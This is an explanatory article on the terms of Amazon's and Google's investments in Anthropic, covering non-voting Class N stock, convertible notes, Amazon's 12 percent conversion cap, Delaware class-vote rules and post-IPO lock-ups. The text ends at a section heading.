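# Non-voting shares, ownership caps and missing board seats in Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic

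## What Amazon and Google bought, and how the terms became public

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of AI models. Amazon and Google are two of its largest investors. Both are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. They also rent computing power to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and build competing AI models. When Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the two companies together owned about 28 percent of Anthropic. Their shares carry no vote on ordinary matters, and neither company has a seat on the board.

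Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic and loans that convert into such shares. Contracts cap the size of their stakes. Neither company has a board seat, but each has the right to consult Anthropic's management.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under the law of Delaware, the US state where many American companies incorporate. Such a company can make profits and pay them out, but its duties are wider than usual. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law leaves most of this balancing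 to the directors, so the result depends a good deal on who chooses them.

### Three things a share can carry

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on profits, a vote, and some influence over who sits on the board. The claim on profits covers dividends and a portion of the price if someone buys the company. Stockholders vote on matters such as mergers. Influence over the board usually comes from the vote, since stockholders elect the directors, but a large investor can also negotiate a contractual right to name a director. Because the board appoints the chief executive and oversees strategy, a seat on it can matter more than a vote on any one question.

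Anthropic has divided economic rights, voting power and the election of directors among different holders. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the publicly traded Class A stock but no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's seven co-founders, through a company they own, hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors through Class T stock.

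A percentage of ownership in Anthropic therefore measures only a financial interest. Amazon's 14.6 percent stake entitles it to 14.6 percent of any dividend but gives it no share of the general vote.

### The money, from 2022 to the listing

Google invested first, paying $300 million for a 10 percent stake in late 2022, as Jackson reported in *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* (2024). That price valued Anthropic at about $3 billion. In October 2023 Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, in instalments and for non-voting shares, according to Silicon Republic. According to court papers from early 2025, summarised by Data Center Dynamics, Google had by then invested over $3 billion and was due to provide another $750 million that September as convertible debt. In April 2026 Google committed $10 billion in cash at once and a further $30 billion if Anthropic met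 performance targets, as reported in Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

Amazon first invested about a year after Google and used a different method. For more than two years it bought convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on terms fixed in advance. The first two notes were worth $4 billion together, according to *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Game Industry Library (2025), summarising Amazon's quarterly report of October 2025, listed two later payments of $1.3 billion and $1.4 billion. By the end of 2025 Amazon had bought $8 billion of notes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

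In 2026 Amazon began paying cash for Anthropic stock. Under an April agreement, it would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more over time, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). As part of the agreement, Anthropic said it would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. Amazon bought a second $5 billion of non-voting preferred stock before the end of June, which left $15 billion of the $20 billion available. That remainder expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the November listing counts as one, Amazon's commitment runs until May 2029.

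Both April deals valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money, the same valuation at which other investors had bought shares in February. By April, Bloomberg noted, investors were offering to buy in at more than $800 billion. Amazon and Google therefore got their shares at less than half the price other investors seemed ready to pay, though they also brought computing capacity that an ordinary fund could not have supplied.

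| Date | Investor | Amount | Form and conditions | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2022 | Google | $300 million | 10 percent stake | Jackson |
| September 2023 | Amazon | $1.25 billion | Convertible note | CMA |
| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion | $500 million at once, $1.5 billion over time | Silicon Republic |
| March 2024 | Amazon | $2.75 billion | Convertible note | CMA |
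| April to June 2025 | Amazon | $1.3 billion | Convertible notes | Game Industry Library |
| September 2025 (due date) | Google | $750 million | Convertible debt | Data Center Dynamics |
| October to December 2025 (planned) | Amazon | $1.4 billion | Convertible notes, bringing the total for notes since 2023 to $8 billion | Game Industry Library, EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more | Non-voting preferred stock; the rest over time | Bloomberg, EconoTimes |
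| April 2026 | Google | $10 billion, and up to $30 billion more | Cash at once; the rest if Anthropic meets targets | Bloomberg |
| By June 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion | Non-voting preferred stock, out of the $20 billion | EconoTimes |
| November 2026 | Google | $10 billion | Class N stock at the listing price | Final prospectus |

Google made its last purchase alongside the public offering, when Anthropic privately sold $26 billion of Class N stock to seven technology companies. Google took $10 billion of it, which counted against money it had already promised. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the purchase cut Google's remaining commitment from $20 billion to $10 billion, so Anthropic received the cash earlier and without the conditions attached to it, but can ask for $10 billion less later. Amazon took no part in the private sale. Its holding comes from earlier investments,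 including notes that converted into shares when Anthropic went public.

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. The final prospectus, dated 19 November 2026, gives Amazon's and Google's stakes, which Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Amazon holds 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6 percent, worth about $161 billion at the offer price. Google holds 1.77 billion shares, or 13.4 percent, worth about $147 billion. All of these shares are Class N stock.

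Amazon had paid in about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including the $10 billion at the listing, which left the two companies with a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion. Google had therefore invested about $23 billion before the listing, but its payments up to the first April instalment add up to only about $14 billion. Most of the difference is probably a first $10 billion of the conditional $30 billion, which would also explain why $20 billion of that promise remained in November.

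These percentages are based on the stock outstanding after the offering and the private sale. They exclude the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy, which dilute both companies slightly, and the notes that Amazon has not yet converted. With the notes included, Amazon's stake would be 23.6 percent.

### How the terms became public

For the first few years the companies announced sums of money and said little about what the money had bought. The first detailed account came from the CMA, which examined both partnerships in 2024 to decide whether it could review them as mergers, and concluded that it could not. It published its decision on Amazon in October of that year and its decision on Google, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), on 24 December. (Alphabet is Google's parent company.)

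The CMA could demand documents from the companies, so its decisions are strong evidence of how the deals were structured. They established that Google held non-voting shares, that both investors' notes would convert only into non-voting stock, that Google had no right to a board seat, and that both companies could consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues. Google's consultation right was in a side letter, a private agreement that gives one investor rights beyond those in the main investment documents. Google and Anthropic signed the first version in October 2022, but the CMA learned of the rights in it only on 18 April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon.

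The decisions are much less useful for numbers. At the companies' request, the CMA removed Google's percentage, the sums Google had paid, and the proportion of its computing power that Anthropic bought from each supplier. It also removed the descriptions of some rights. The published text describes only one of the three rights it lists for Google, and two of the three for Amazon.

Google's percentage became public through a different legal dispute, the US Justice Department's case against Google over its monopoly in internet search. For a time, the department wanted the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, and Anthropic asked to take part in the hearing on remedies. In its request, described in MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*, Anthropic disclosed that Google owned a minority of the company. *The New York Times* then obtained court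 papers with the figures and reported them in March 2025. According to Data Center Dynamics's account of that report, Google owned 14 percent, could own no more than 15 percent, and had no votes, board seats or board observers, who may attend board meetings without voting.

No comparable leak revealed Amazon's percentage stake. However, Amazon's quarterly reports, which US law requires of listed companies, disclosed the cash it had invested and its own estimate of what the investment was worth. In the spring of 2026 that estimate was $42.2 billion for the notes and $32 billion for non-voting preferred stock, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Estimates like these depend on a valuation model. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of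 the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. The comparison covered eighteen business ties between Anthropic and its partners, and both sides named the tie in their 2026 filings in only four cases. Amazon was one of the four and Google was not, so Google's stake was even harder to follow through its own reports.

Outsiders could only guess at the missing figures. In June 2026 Nolan cited estimates for Amazon in the mid-to-high teens and, for Google, repeated the 14 percent from the court papers, by then more than a year old. On the same day, *3 Stocks Poised to Make Billions from the Anthropic IPO* (Ehsan, 2026) gave 21 percent for Amazon and 15 percent for Google. The 21 percent is well above Amazon's final 14.6 percent but below the 23.6 percent it would hold if it converted everything. Before the listing, the size of Amazon's stake depended on how many of the notes one counted as shares.

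By then Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. That month, PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, still treated basic questions as open, including whether the founders would have control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status.

The public version of the registration statement followed on 26 October 2026, with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews these exhibits, which include the company's charter documents, an investors' rights agreement, the agreements that govern the Trust and the founders' company, and financing agreements with Google, Amazon's cloud business and the chip company Broadcom. Outsiders could read much of the wording for the first time, but they still could not work out who owned how much, because Anthropic had left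 the share price and the number of shares blank. EconoTimes pointed out that day that no one could use the document to rank the owners after the listing.

The least accurate estimate came in the days that followed, when Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the news site TechCrunch that Google's stake had probably fallen to about 5.6 percent. He reasoned that Anthropic had issued so many new shares in its large funding rounds that Google's old 14 percent stake must have shrunk. 董 repeated the estimate in *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*. About three weeks later, on 17 November, Anthropic disclosed projected stakes of 14.7 percent for Amazon and 13.7 percent for Google.

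The old figure from the court papers turned out to be much closer than the newer estimate, and different share counts don't seem to explain the gap. The press put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion at the listing, which at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, against some 13 billion outstanding. The larger number presumably includes stock that employees' options and unconverted notes would create. Even on that count, Google's holding comes to nearly 10 percent, or about 9 percent without the shares it bought at the listing. More likely, Google kept adding to its stake while others diluted it. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) explains that part of Google's holding came from converted notes, which someone who followed only the announced share sales could easily have missed.

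The percentages changed once more before trading began. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explained that the projections assumed a price of $74 a share and an offering of 825 million shares. At $83, Google's fixed $10 billion bought about 120 million shares instead of 135 million, and the offering had grown to roughly 980 million shares. The final stakes were therefore 14.6 percent for Amazon and 13.4 percent for Google, which replace the November projections and all earlier estimates.

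Some of the terms are still secret. Rijo found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out, including the revenue targets that Anthropic must reach to unlock Google's money, the units of computing capacity that unlock Amazon's, the prices of Google's chips, and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. Anthropic released some conversion prices for Amazon's notes on 17 November. The missing targets are a more serious omission for judging the investors' influence, because without them outsiders cannot tell how hard the remaining billions are to earn. SEC rules let a company withhold details that it treats as private or confidential and considers not material, meaning not important to an investor's decision.

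## Non-voting shares: what they withhold and what they keep

Until the listing in November 2026, Amazon and Google held their Anthropic shares as non-voting preferred stock. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock because its holders typically get their money back before common stockholders receive anything if the company fails or is sold at a low price. Preferred stock usually carries votes too, and other investors held voting preferred stock in Anthropic. Amazon also held convertible notes, which could convert only into non-voting stock.

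Preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company goes public. Amazon's and Google's shares became Class N common stock, which has no priority over other common stock. Losing the priority that preferred stock carries probably mattered little to them, because investors valued Anthropic so highly.

### The five classes

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock and offered only Class A to the public, as Lichtenberg noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The table below follows the description in Anthropic's registration statement.

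| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class A | One per share; all Class A shares together have 49.9 percent of the general vote | Full | Public investors, employees and other stockholders |
| Class N | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google |
| Class T | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
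| Class F | A single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote | None | The founders' company |
| Class E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the founders |

Three of the classes only allocate power, and nobody can earn anything from them. All of the economic value of Anthropic's common stock is therefore in Class A and Class N. Rijo found in the exhibits to the filing that Class E disappears if its holder goes to work for a rival.

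After the underwriters bought their extra shares, Anthropic had about 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so about 42 percent of the stock has no ordinary vote. Amazon and Google hold roughly two thirds of the Class N shares, and other business partners, such as Nvidia and Microsoft, hold some of the rest.

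### What a Class N share gives its holder

Apart from voting and conversion, Class N shares have the same rights as Class A shares, including an equal claim on whatever is left if Anthropic closes down. Dividends look unlikely for now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the filing has a section headed "There Will Be No Dividends" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In practice, then, shareholders would gain mostly from a rise in the share price.

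Delaware law also gives some rights to every stockholder, with or without a vote. A stockholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, can ask to inspect certain company records. Stockholders can also sue directors who breach their duties.

Stockholders in a public benefit corporation can also sue directors for failing in their balancing duty. If the company is listed, they must own at least 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth of it, whichever is less. Class N holders can sue on the same terms as other stockholders, and Amazon and Google each own far more than the minimum. Winning would be much harder, because the law protects directors whose decision was informed and disinterested unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it.

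### The votes that the law still requires

The words "except as otherwise required by law" in Anthropic's description of Class N refer mainly to section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporation law, which deals with changes to a company's charter, the founding document that sets out the rights of each class of stock. Even a non-voting class gets a separate vote on a charter amendment that would:

- increase or decrease the number of shares that the company may issue in that class;
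- change the par value of those shares, a nominal amount with little practical importance today; or
- change the powers, preferences or special rights of the class in a way that harms it.

If Anthropic wanted to pay Class N holders half the dividend that Class A holders receive, its board would first have to propose an amendment. The amendment would then need a majority of the general vote, which the founders' company can supply by itself, and a majority of all outstanding Class N shares. Class N holders could therefore block the change, but they could not use the same procedure to demand an amendment of their own.

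Amazon has about 34 percent of the Class N shares and Google about 31 percent. Neither has a majority alone, but together they could approve or block any amendment that needs the class's consent. If Amazon converted all of its remaining notes, which its ownership cap currently prevents, it would hold nearly half of the class.

However, the protection does not cover every change that affects non-voting stockholders. Fox and Snap, two companies with non-voting shares, amended their charters to shield senior officers from some lawsuits. Holders of the non-voting shares argued that they had lost part of their right to sue and should have been given a class vote. In January 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because all stockholders had the right to sue and it was therefore not a special right of the non-voting class.

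The same reasoning would leave Class N holders without a vote on many changes that might matter to them. Anthropic could probably reword its public purpose or change the size of its board without asking them, as long as it didn't change the terms of Class N. Delaware cases going back to 1942 also allow a company to create new stock that ranks ahead of an existing class without that class's separate consent. The existing shares would be worse off, but their terms would stay the same.

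A charter can narrow the protection further by letting the general vote alone decide how many shares of a class the company may issue. Delaware companies with several classes of stock often include such a clause. At Anthropic, it would let the founders' company approve the creation of more Class N shares even if Amazon and Google objected. The clause cannot remove the class vote on harmful changes to the class's special rights.

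### Mergers and appraisal

Section 242(b)(2) gives Class N holders much less protection in a merger. A Delaware merger normally needs approval from a majority of the stock entitled to vote, which excludes non-voting shares. Delaware's courts treat mergers separately from charter amendments, even when a merger eliminates a class of stock. Holders of a class therefore get a class vote on a merger only if the charter specifically gives them one. If Class N has only the votes that the law requires, Amazon and Google would usually have no vote on a sale of Anthropic, even to one of their competitors.

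Non-voting stockholders would still receive notice of the stockholder meeting on a merger, because Delaware requires it. They might also have appraisal rights, which allow a stockholder who objects to the terms of a merger to ask a court to determine the fair value of the shares and to receive that amount in cash. Stockholders do not need a vote to have these rights. Appraisal does not stop the merger, so it protects the value of an investment without giving the investor any control over who buys the company.

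Class N holders could have a stronger right to appraisal than Class A holders. Delaware generally denies appraisal to holders of listed shares if they receive only other listed shares in the merger. Anthropic applied to list only Class A, and Class N probably has too few holders to fall under a similar rule for widely held stock. In a takeover for cash, both classes could normally seek appraisal. But sophisticated investors can give up the right in advance by contract, as the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2021.

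### How much the missing vote matters

Before the listing, no founders' share existed, and a vote would have had more influence. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by loops on the forum LessWrong, describes the board that October. The Trust chose four of the seven directors, common stockholders chose two, and holders of voting preferred stock chose one, Yasmin Razavi. Amazon's and Google's preferred stock did not count in the election for Razavi's seat.

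If their shares had carried votes, the two companies would have had considerable influence over that seat. Google alone owned 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, and its percentage of the preferred stock was presumably higher, since preferred stock made up only part of the company. Besides having one of the board's seven votes, the preferred stockholders' director was asked to approve certain new issues of stock, and anti-dilution provisions took effect if the director did not.

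Under an earlier charter, one way for stockholders to override the Trust required 85 percent of the general voting power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis published by AI Lab Watch, showed that the charter expressly excluded non-voting preferred stock from the count. If those shares had carried votes, a group with just over 15 percent could have blocked that route, and Google alone was close to that level. Without votes, Amazon and Google could not help to override the Trust or to protect it.

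Since the listing, the general vote has elected three of the seven directors, and the Class F share provides a majority of that vote. If each Class N share carried one vote and the founders' company kept its 50.1 percent of the vote, all the other stock would divide the remaining 49.9 percent. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the stock, so it would have 14.6 × 0.499, or about 7.3 percent of the vote. Google owns 13.4 percent, so it would have 13.4 × 0.499, or about 6.7 percent.

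The next table compares that imaginary arrangement with the real one. It includes the founders' personal holdings, which the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. put at 12.6 percent of the stock, on the assumption that they are all Class A shares. Like the official ownership percentages, it leaves out the underwriters' extra shares.

| Holder | Percentage of the stock | Percentage of the general vote now | Percentage if Class N could vote |
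| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' company (Class F) | 0 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Founders' own shares | 12.6 | 11.0 | 6.3 |
| Amazon | 14.6 | 0 | 7.3 |
| Google | 13.4 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Other Class N holders | 14.7 | 0 | 7.3 |
| Other Class A holders | 44.7 | 38.9 | 22.3 |

If their shares carried votes, Amazon and Google would together have 14 percent of the vote and would still lose to the founders on anything decided by a simple majority. Their lack of votes therefore denies them a say in the company's affairs, but they would not have had control anyway. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan, notes that Class A holders may also have little practical influence.

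A minority vote can still be useful. If two of the largest investors publicly voted against a director or a merger, other stockholders would notice and the board might be embarrassed. Fourteen percent of the vote could also matter if a decision needed more than a simple majority. Because Class N shares do not vote, that potential influence goes to the Class A holders. Class A holders outside the founding group have about 39 percent of the general vote, compared with the 22 percent they would have if every Class N share counted.

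The founders' majority may also not last. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If the Class F share lost its votes and Class N shares had one vote each, Amazon and Google would together have 28 percent of the general vote, which could sway a contested election for the three seats the Trust does not fill. Under the actual terms they would still have no vote, so the restriction would matter more than it does today.

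### What happens when the shares change hands

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells or transfers it to an unaffiliated third party. An affiliate is, roughly, a company under the same control as the holder. Amazon could presumably move its shares to one of its own subsidiaries without creating any votes, but selling them to a pension fund would turn them into voting stock. The word "generally" in Anthropic's description leaves room for exceptions. The charter's wording would determine whether lending the shares or pledging them as security for a loan converts them.

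This makes Class N quite different from many other non-voting shares. Class C shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, trade on the stock exchange and remain non-voting whoever buys them. Anthropic's Class N shares are non-voting only while the original holder or its affiliates own them. A buyer gets the vote, and so has no reason to demand a discount. Amazon and Google therefore give up influence while they own the shares, but the restriction doesn't lower the resale price.

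If Amazon sold its entire holding, its 1.94 billion shares would become Class A, raising that class from 7.73 billion shares to 9.67 billion. The buyers would own a fifth of the class and have about 10 percent of the general vote. This is more than the 7.3 percent in the earlier example because Google's shares and the rest of Class N would still have no vote. If Google also sold its entire holding, the buyers of the two stakes would together have about 16 percent.

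Existing Class A holders would lose voting power in either case, even though Anthropic had issued no new stock and their economic stake had not changed. The founders' company would keep its 50.1 percent. An open-market sale would probably spread the new votes among many investors, but a private sale could give a large block to one buyer whom neither the founders nor the Trust had chosen. The possibility of a large sale may itself give Amazon and Google some leverage.

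They cannot sell everything immediately. Most of Anthropic's existing stockholders agreed to lock-ups, which are promises not to sell for a certain period after a listing. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that employees' options and convertible notes could still create. MarketWatch gives the following schedule for releasing shares of both classes:

| Date | Maximum number of shares released |
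| --- | --- |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | About 1.7 billion |

More shares follow over the rest of the year. The schedule does not divide the shares by holder, so it does not show how many of the early ones belong to Amazon or Google. But the first four releases total about 1.3 billion shares, fewer than Amazon alone owns. If the lock-ups cover all of Amazon's shares, it cannot sell its whole stake before Anthropic publishes its annual results.

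Securities law separately requires an investor who bought shares privately to wait, usually six months, before selling them to the public, unless the company registers them for resale. For the $10 billion of stock that Google bought at the listing, that means until about May 2027. Large investors often negotiate a right to make the company register their shares sooner, usually in an investors' rights agreement, and Anthropic has one.

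Amazon or Google could in principle gain votes by buying Class A shares on the stock exchange. Class A stock is not convertible, so the shares would not become Class N when either company bought them. The share terms alone therefore do not guarantee that either company will remain without a vote. Preventing such purchases would require a separate contract or action by a competition authority.

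## Convertible notes and ownership caps: how far each stake can grow

The limits on how many Anthropic shares Amazon and Google may own are in separate contracts with each company, not in the terms of Class N stock. Amazon's limit is in the terms of its convertible notes, which still account for more than 40% of the Anthropic shares it owns or could claim.

### How Amazon's notes work

A convertible note is a loan whose principal, the sum lent, the company promises to repay on an agreed maturity date unless the note has turned into shares by then. The conversion price determines how many shares the investor gets. A $1,000 note with a conversion price of $5 becomes 200 shares, whatever the shares are worth when it converts.

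Young companies often borrow through convertible notes because they can put off agreeing with investors on what the company is worth. The notes typically convert into shares at a discount to the price in the next funding round. Amazon's notes instead have fixed conversion prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note, according to Technopolis News. Both prices are adjusted for Anthropic's ten-for-one stock split in September 2026.

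Amazon bought $8 billion of notes between 2023 and 2025. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that some of them had converted into non-voting preferred stock by the spring of 2026. Just before the listing, $6.2 billion of principal remained, so about $1.8 billion had probably converted early.

The remaining $6.2 billion could become 1.84 billion Class N shares, at an average of about $3.37 a share, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If the two reported prices cover all of these notes, about $2.2 billion converts at $2.09 into roughly 1.05 billion shares, and about $4 billion converts at $5.05 into roughly 0.79 billion. The notes converting at $2.09 would then make up about a third of the money but more than half of the shares.

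Notes of this kind convert when the company lists or someone buys it, as 董 explains. The early conversion suggests that they could also convert during a large funding round. Since the listing, the notes that did not convert have continued as "rollover notes", which can convert at the end of each quarter, always into non-voting stock.

Most of Amazon's current shares in Anthropic also began as convertible notes. Amazon spent $10 billion on preferred stock in 2026, but at that year's prices, this could have bought only a few hundred million of the 1.94 billion shares it holds.

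The rollover notes also protect Amazon if Anthropic's stock collapses. They convert at the lowest of the fixed price of $3.37, the $83 offering price and a ten-day average of the stock price. The fixed price is the lowest, and the number of shares stays the same, unless the stock loses about 96 percent of its value. At an average of $2, $1,000 of principal would convert into 500 shares, compared with about 300 at the fixed price.

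### Why the fixed price matters

A fixed conversion price gives the lender a set number of shares, so the notes become more valuable whenever the share price rises. Anthropic set the offering price at $83, above the $74 midpoint of its estimated range. At the higher price, Google's fixed $10 billion bought fewer shares, but Amazon's 1.84 billion shares were worth $16.6 billion more, Cape Fear Advisors calculated.

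At $83 each, those shares were worth $152.8 billion, almost 25 times the $6.2 billion that Amazon had lent. Most of the increase came within a few months. The table uses Amazon's June figure as reported by 董 and the September figures that Cape Fear Advisors collected from both companies' filings.

| Date | Basis of the valuation | Value of the notes | Value per share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 June 2026 | Amazon's accounts | $97.9 billion | About $53 |
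| 30 September 2026 | Anthropic's accounts | $130.5 billion | About $71 |
| 30 September 2026 | Amazon's accounts | $146.2 billion | About $79 |
| 19 November 2026 | Offering price | $152.8 billion | $83 |

Some difference between the two September figures is normal, because a company valuing its own debt considers the chance that it will fail to pay, and the lender may judge that chance differently. Neither company has explained why the gap was as large as $15.7 billion.

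Companies usually record a loan at roughly the amount they owe, but Anthropic records these notes at fair value, an estimate of what they would fetch in a sale. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, which increased the liability in its accounts. Under accounting rules, that increase is a loss for the period.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's combined loss on convertible notes, derivatives and SAFEs (agreements to issue shares later) was $72.4 billion. Over the first nine months, the notes alone produced a charge of $94.3 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, more than the $81.3 billion raised in the public offering. The charge was non-cash, so it did not reduce the money Anthropic had to spend on computers or salaries.

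When Amazon converts its notes at $3.37 a share, Anthropic issues stock for a small fraction of its market value, which dilutes the other stockholders. Investors who bought at the listing could take this into account because the final prospectus disclosed the notes. The widely quoted valuation of $1.5 trillion already included the shares that the notes could convert into.

The charges will probably continue while the rollover notes exist. The notes represent 1.55 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $1.55 billion. Zinner reported that Anthropic's stock closed at $88.91 on 20 November. That was $5.91 above the offering price, enough to add about $9.1 billion to the value of the notes. If the stock falls, Anthropic will record a gain, also without receiving any cash. Once notes convert, they stop affecting profits this way, because a company does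 not revalue its own shares each quarter.

### What Amazon has as a lender

Amazon has some protection on its notes that it no longer has on its shares, since its preferred stock became common stock at the listing. Anthropic must repay in cash any rollover notes that have not converted by the maturity date, while a stockholder who wants to get out has to find a buyer. Lenders also get paid before stockholders if a company becomes insolvent.

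This protection covers only a small part of what the notes are worth. At the average conversion price, the rollover notes have a principal of about $5.2 billion, while the shares they could become were worth about $128 billion at the offering price. A claim to that principal ahead of the stockholders would be useful if Anthropic failed, but if Anthropic is doing well at maturity, repayment would give Amazon only about 4 percent of the value of the shares.

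The maturity date therefore puts more pressure on Amazon than on Anthropic. As it approaches, Amazon will want to convert its remaining notes, and it may have to waive its ownership cap or sell some of its existing shares to do so.

When 董 wrote about the filing in October, Amazon's notes were Anthropic's only debt. Other lenders may join Amazon. According to Rijo, Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips. The contracts would determine whether Amazon or Broadcom had the first claim to repayment.

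Loan agreements can also give a lender influence while the company is healthy. They usually list events of default, such as a missed payment, after which the lender can demand its money early. They may also contain covenants, which are promises to do or avoid certain things. A company might promise not to borrow above a certain amount or sell its main business without the lender's consent, which works much like a veto. Broadcom's agreement has a milder penalty, raising the interest rate on new notes from 9 to 13 percent during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

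It is unclear whether Amazon has any rights of this kind. 董, Technopolis News and Cape Fear Advisors describe the conversion terms of its notes without mentioning a covenant or a veto. The omission is only weak evidence that none exists, because short accounts of a loan tend to leave out routine terms.

A right to demand early repayment would give Amazon little leverage. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the private sale after costs, according to Zinner, and could easily repay $5.2 billion. Amazon would also be giving up shares worth far more than the cash it received. A covenant requiring Amazon's consent to new borrowing or a merger would give it more power, because Amazon could refuse or ask for something in return.

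### Amazon's 12 percent cap

Lichtenberg explains that Amazon's notes can convert only while its stake in Anthropic stays at or below 12 percent. Amazon may waive this limit but chose not to for the listing. As a result, notes representing 293 million shares converted and notes representing 1.55 billion shares did not.

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the 13.22 billion Anthropic shares that existed after the offering and the private sale. Its cap uses a different share count: 12 percent of Anthropic's "partially diluted" capital, according to 董. A diluted count adds some or all of the shares that would exist if notes and options became stock, so the same holding is a smaller percentage. 董 does not say which notes and options this count includes.

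The number of notes that converted gives some idea of how large a share count the cap uses. Amazon's preferred stock became about 1.64 billion shares at the listing, which would have been 12.7 percent of the outstanding stock even if no notes had converted. A 12 percent cap based on outstanding stock would therefore have blocked every note, but some notes did convert, into 293 million shares. For Amazon's total of 1.94 billion shares to fit within 12 percent, the count must have been at least about 16.1 billion shares.

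The "partially diluted" share count was probably close to the implied figure, since the notes appear to convert as far as the cap allows. Cape Fear Advisors derived a widest count of 18.14 billion shares from the final prospectus, including employees' options and stock awards and Amazon's rollover notes. On that count, Amazon could have converted notes into another 240 million shares. Without the rollover notes, the widest count falls to 16.6 billion, much nearer to the implied figure. The "partially diluted" count may include most employee awards and leave out Amazon's unconverted notes, but only the definition in the contract could confirm this.

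The next table shows how much the choice of share count changes both companies' percentages. The smallest count leaves out 847 million shares that Anthropic gave to its Public Benefit Fund. A wholly owned subsidiary holds these shares, so they exist legally, but accounting rules exclude them.

| Share count | Number of shares | Amazon's present shares | Google's present shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
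| Outstanding for accounting purposes | 12.37 billion | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| Legally outstanding after the offering and private sale | 13.22 billion | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| The same, with the underwriters' extra shares | 13.37 billion | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| Smallest count that fits Amazon's cap | 16.1 billion | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Widest count | 18.14 billion | 10.7% | 9.8% |

The cap applied at the listing and will apply again at the end of each quarter, starting on 31 December 2026. It limits conversion, and no published account describes a requirement that Amazon sell shares if its percentage rises for another reason.

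More notes can convert when Anthropic issues new stock, because the 12 percent cap then allows more shares, but not many will convert this way soon. The underwriters' 147 million extra shares should allow only about 18 million more of Amazon's, or roughly 1 percent of the shares it still holds as notes. For all of Amazon's 3.48 billion shares to fit within 12 percent, the "partially diluted" count would have to reach about 29 billion, close to double its apparent size at the listing.

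Amazon can make room much faster by selling shares. If it sold 500 million shares to outside investors, notes for about 500 million new shares could convert at the end of the quarter. Amazon would then own roughly as many shares as before and have the cash from the sale. By repeating this, it could eventually convert all of its notes without exceeding 12 percent as measured under the cap. The lock-ups may delay large sales until well into 2027, but after that the cap will limit only how much Amazon owns at one time, not how many shares it can receive in total.

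Each sale to outsiders would also add voting Class A stock, and the conversion that followed would replace Amazon's non-voting shares.

### If Amazon converted everything

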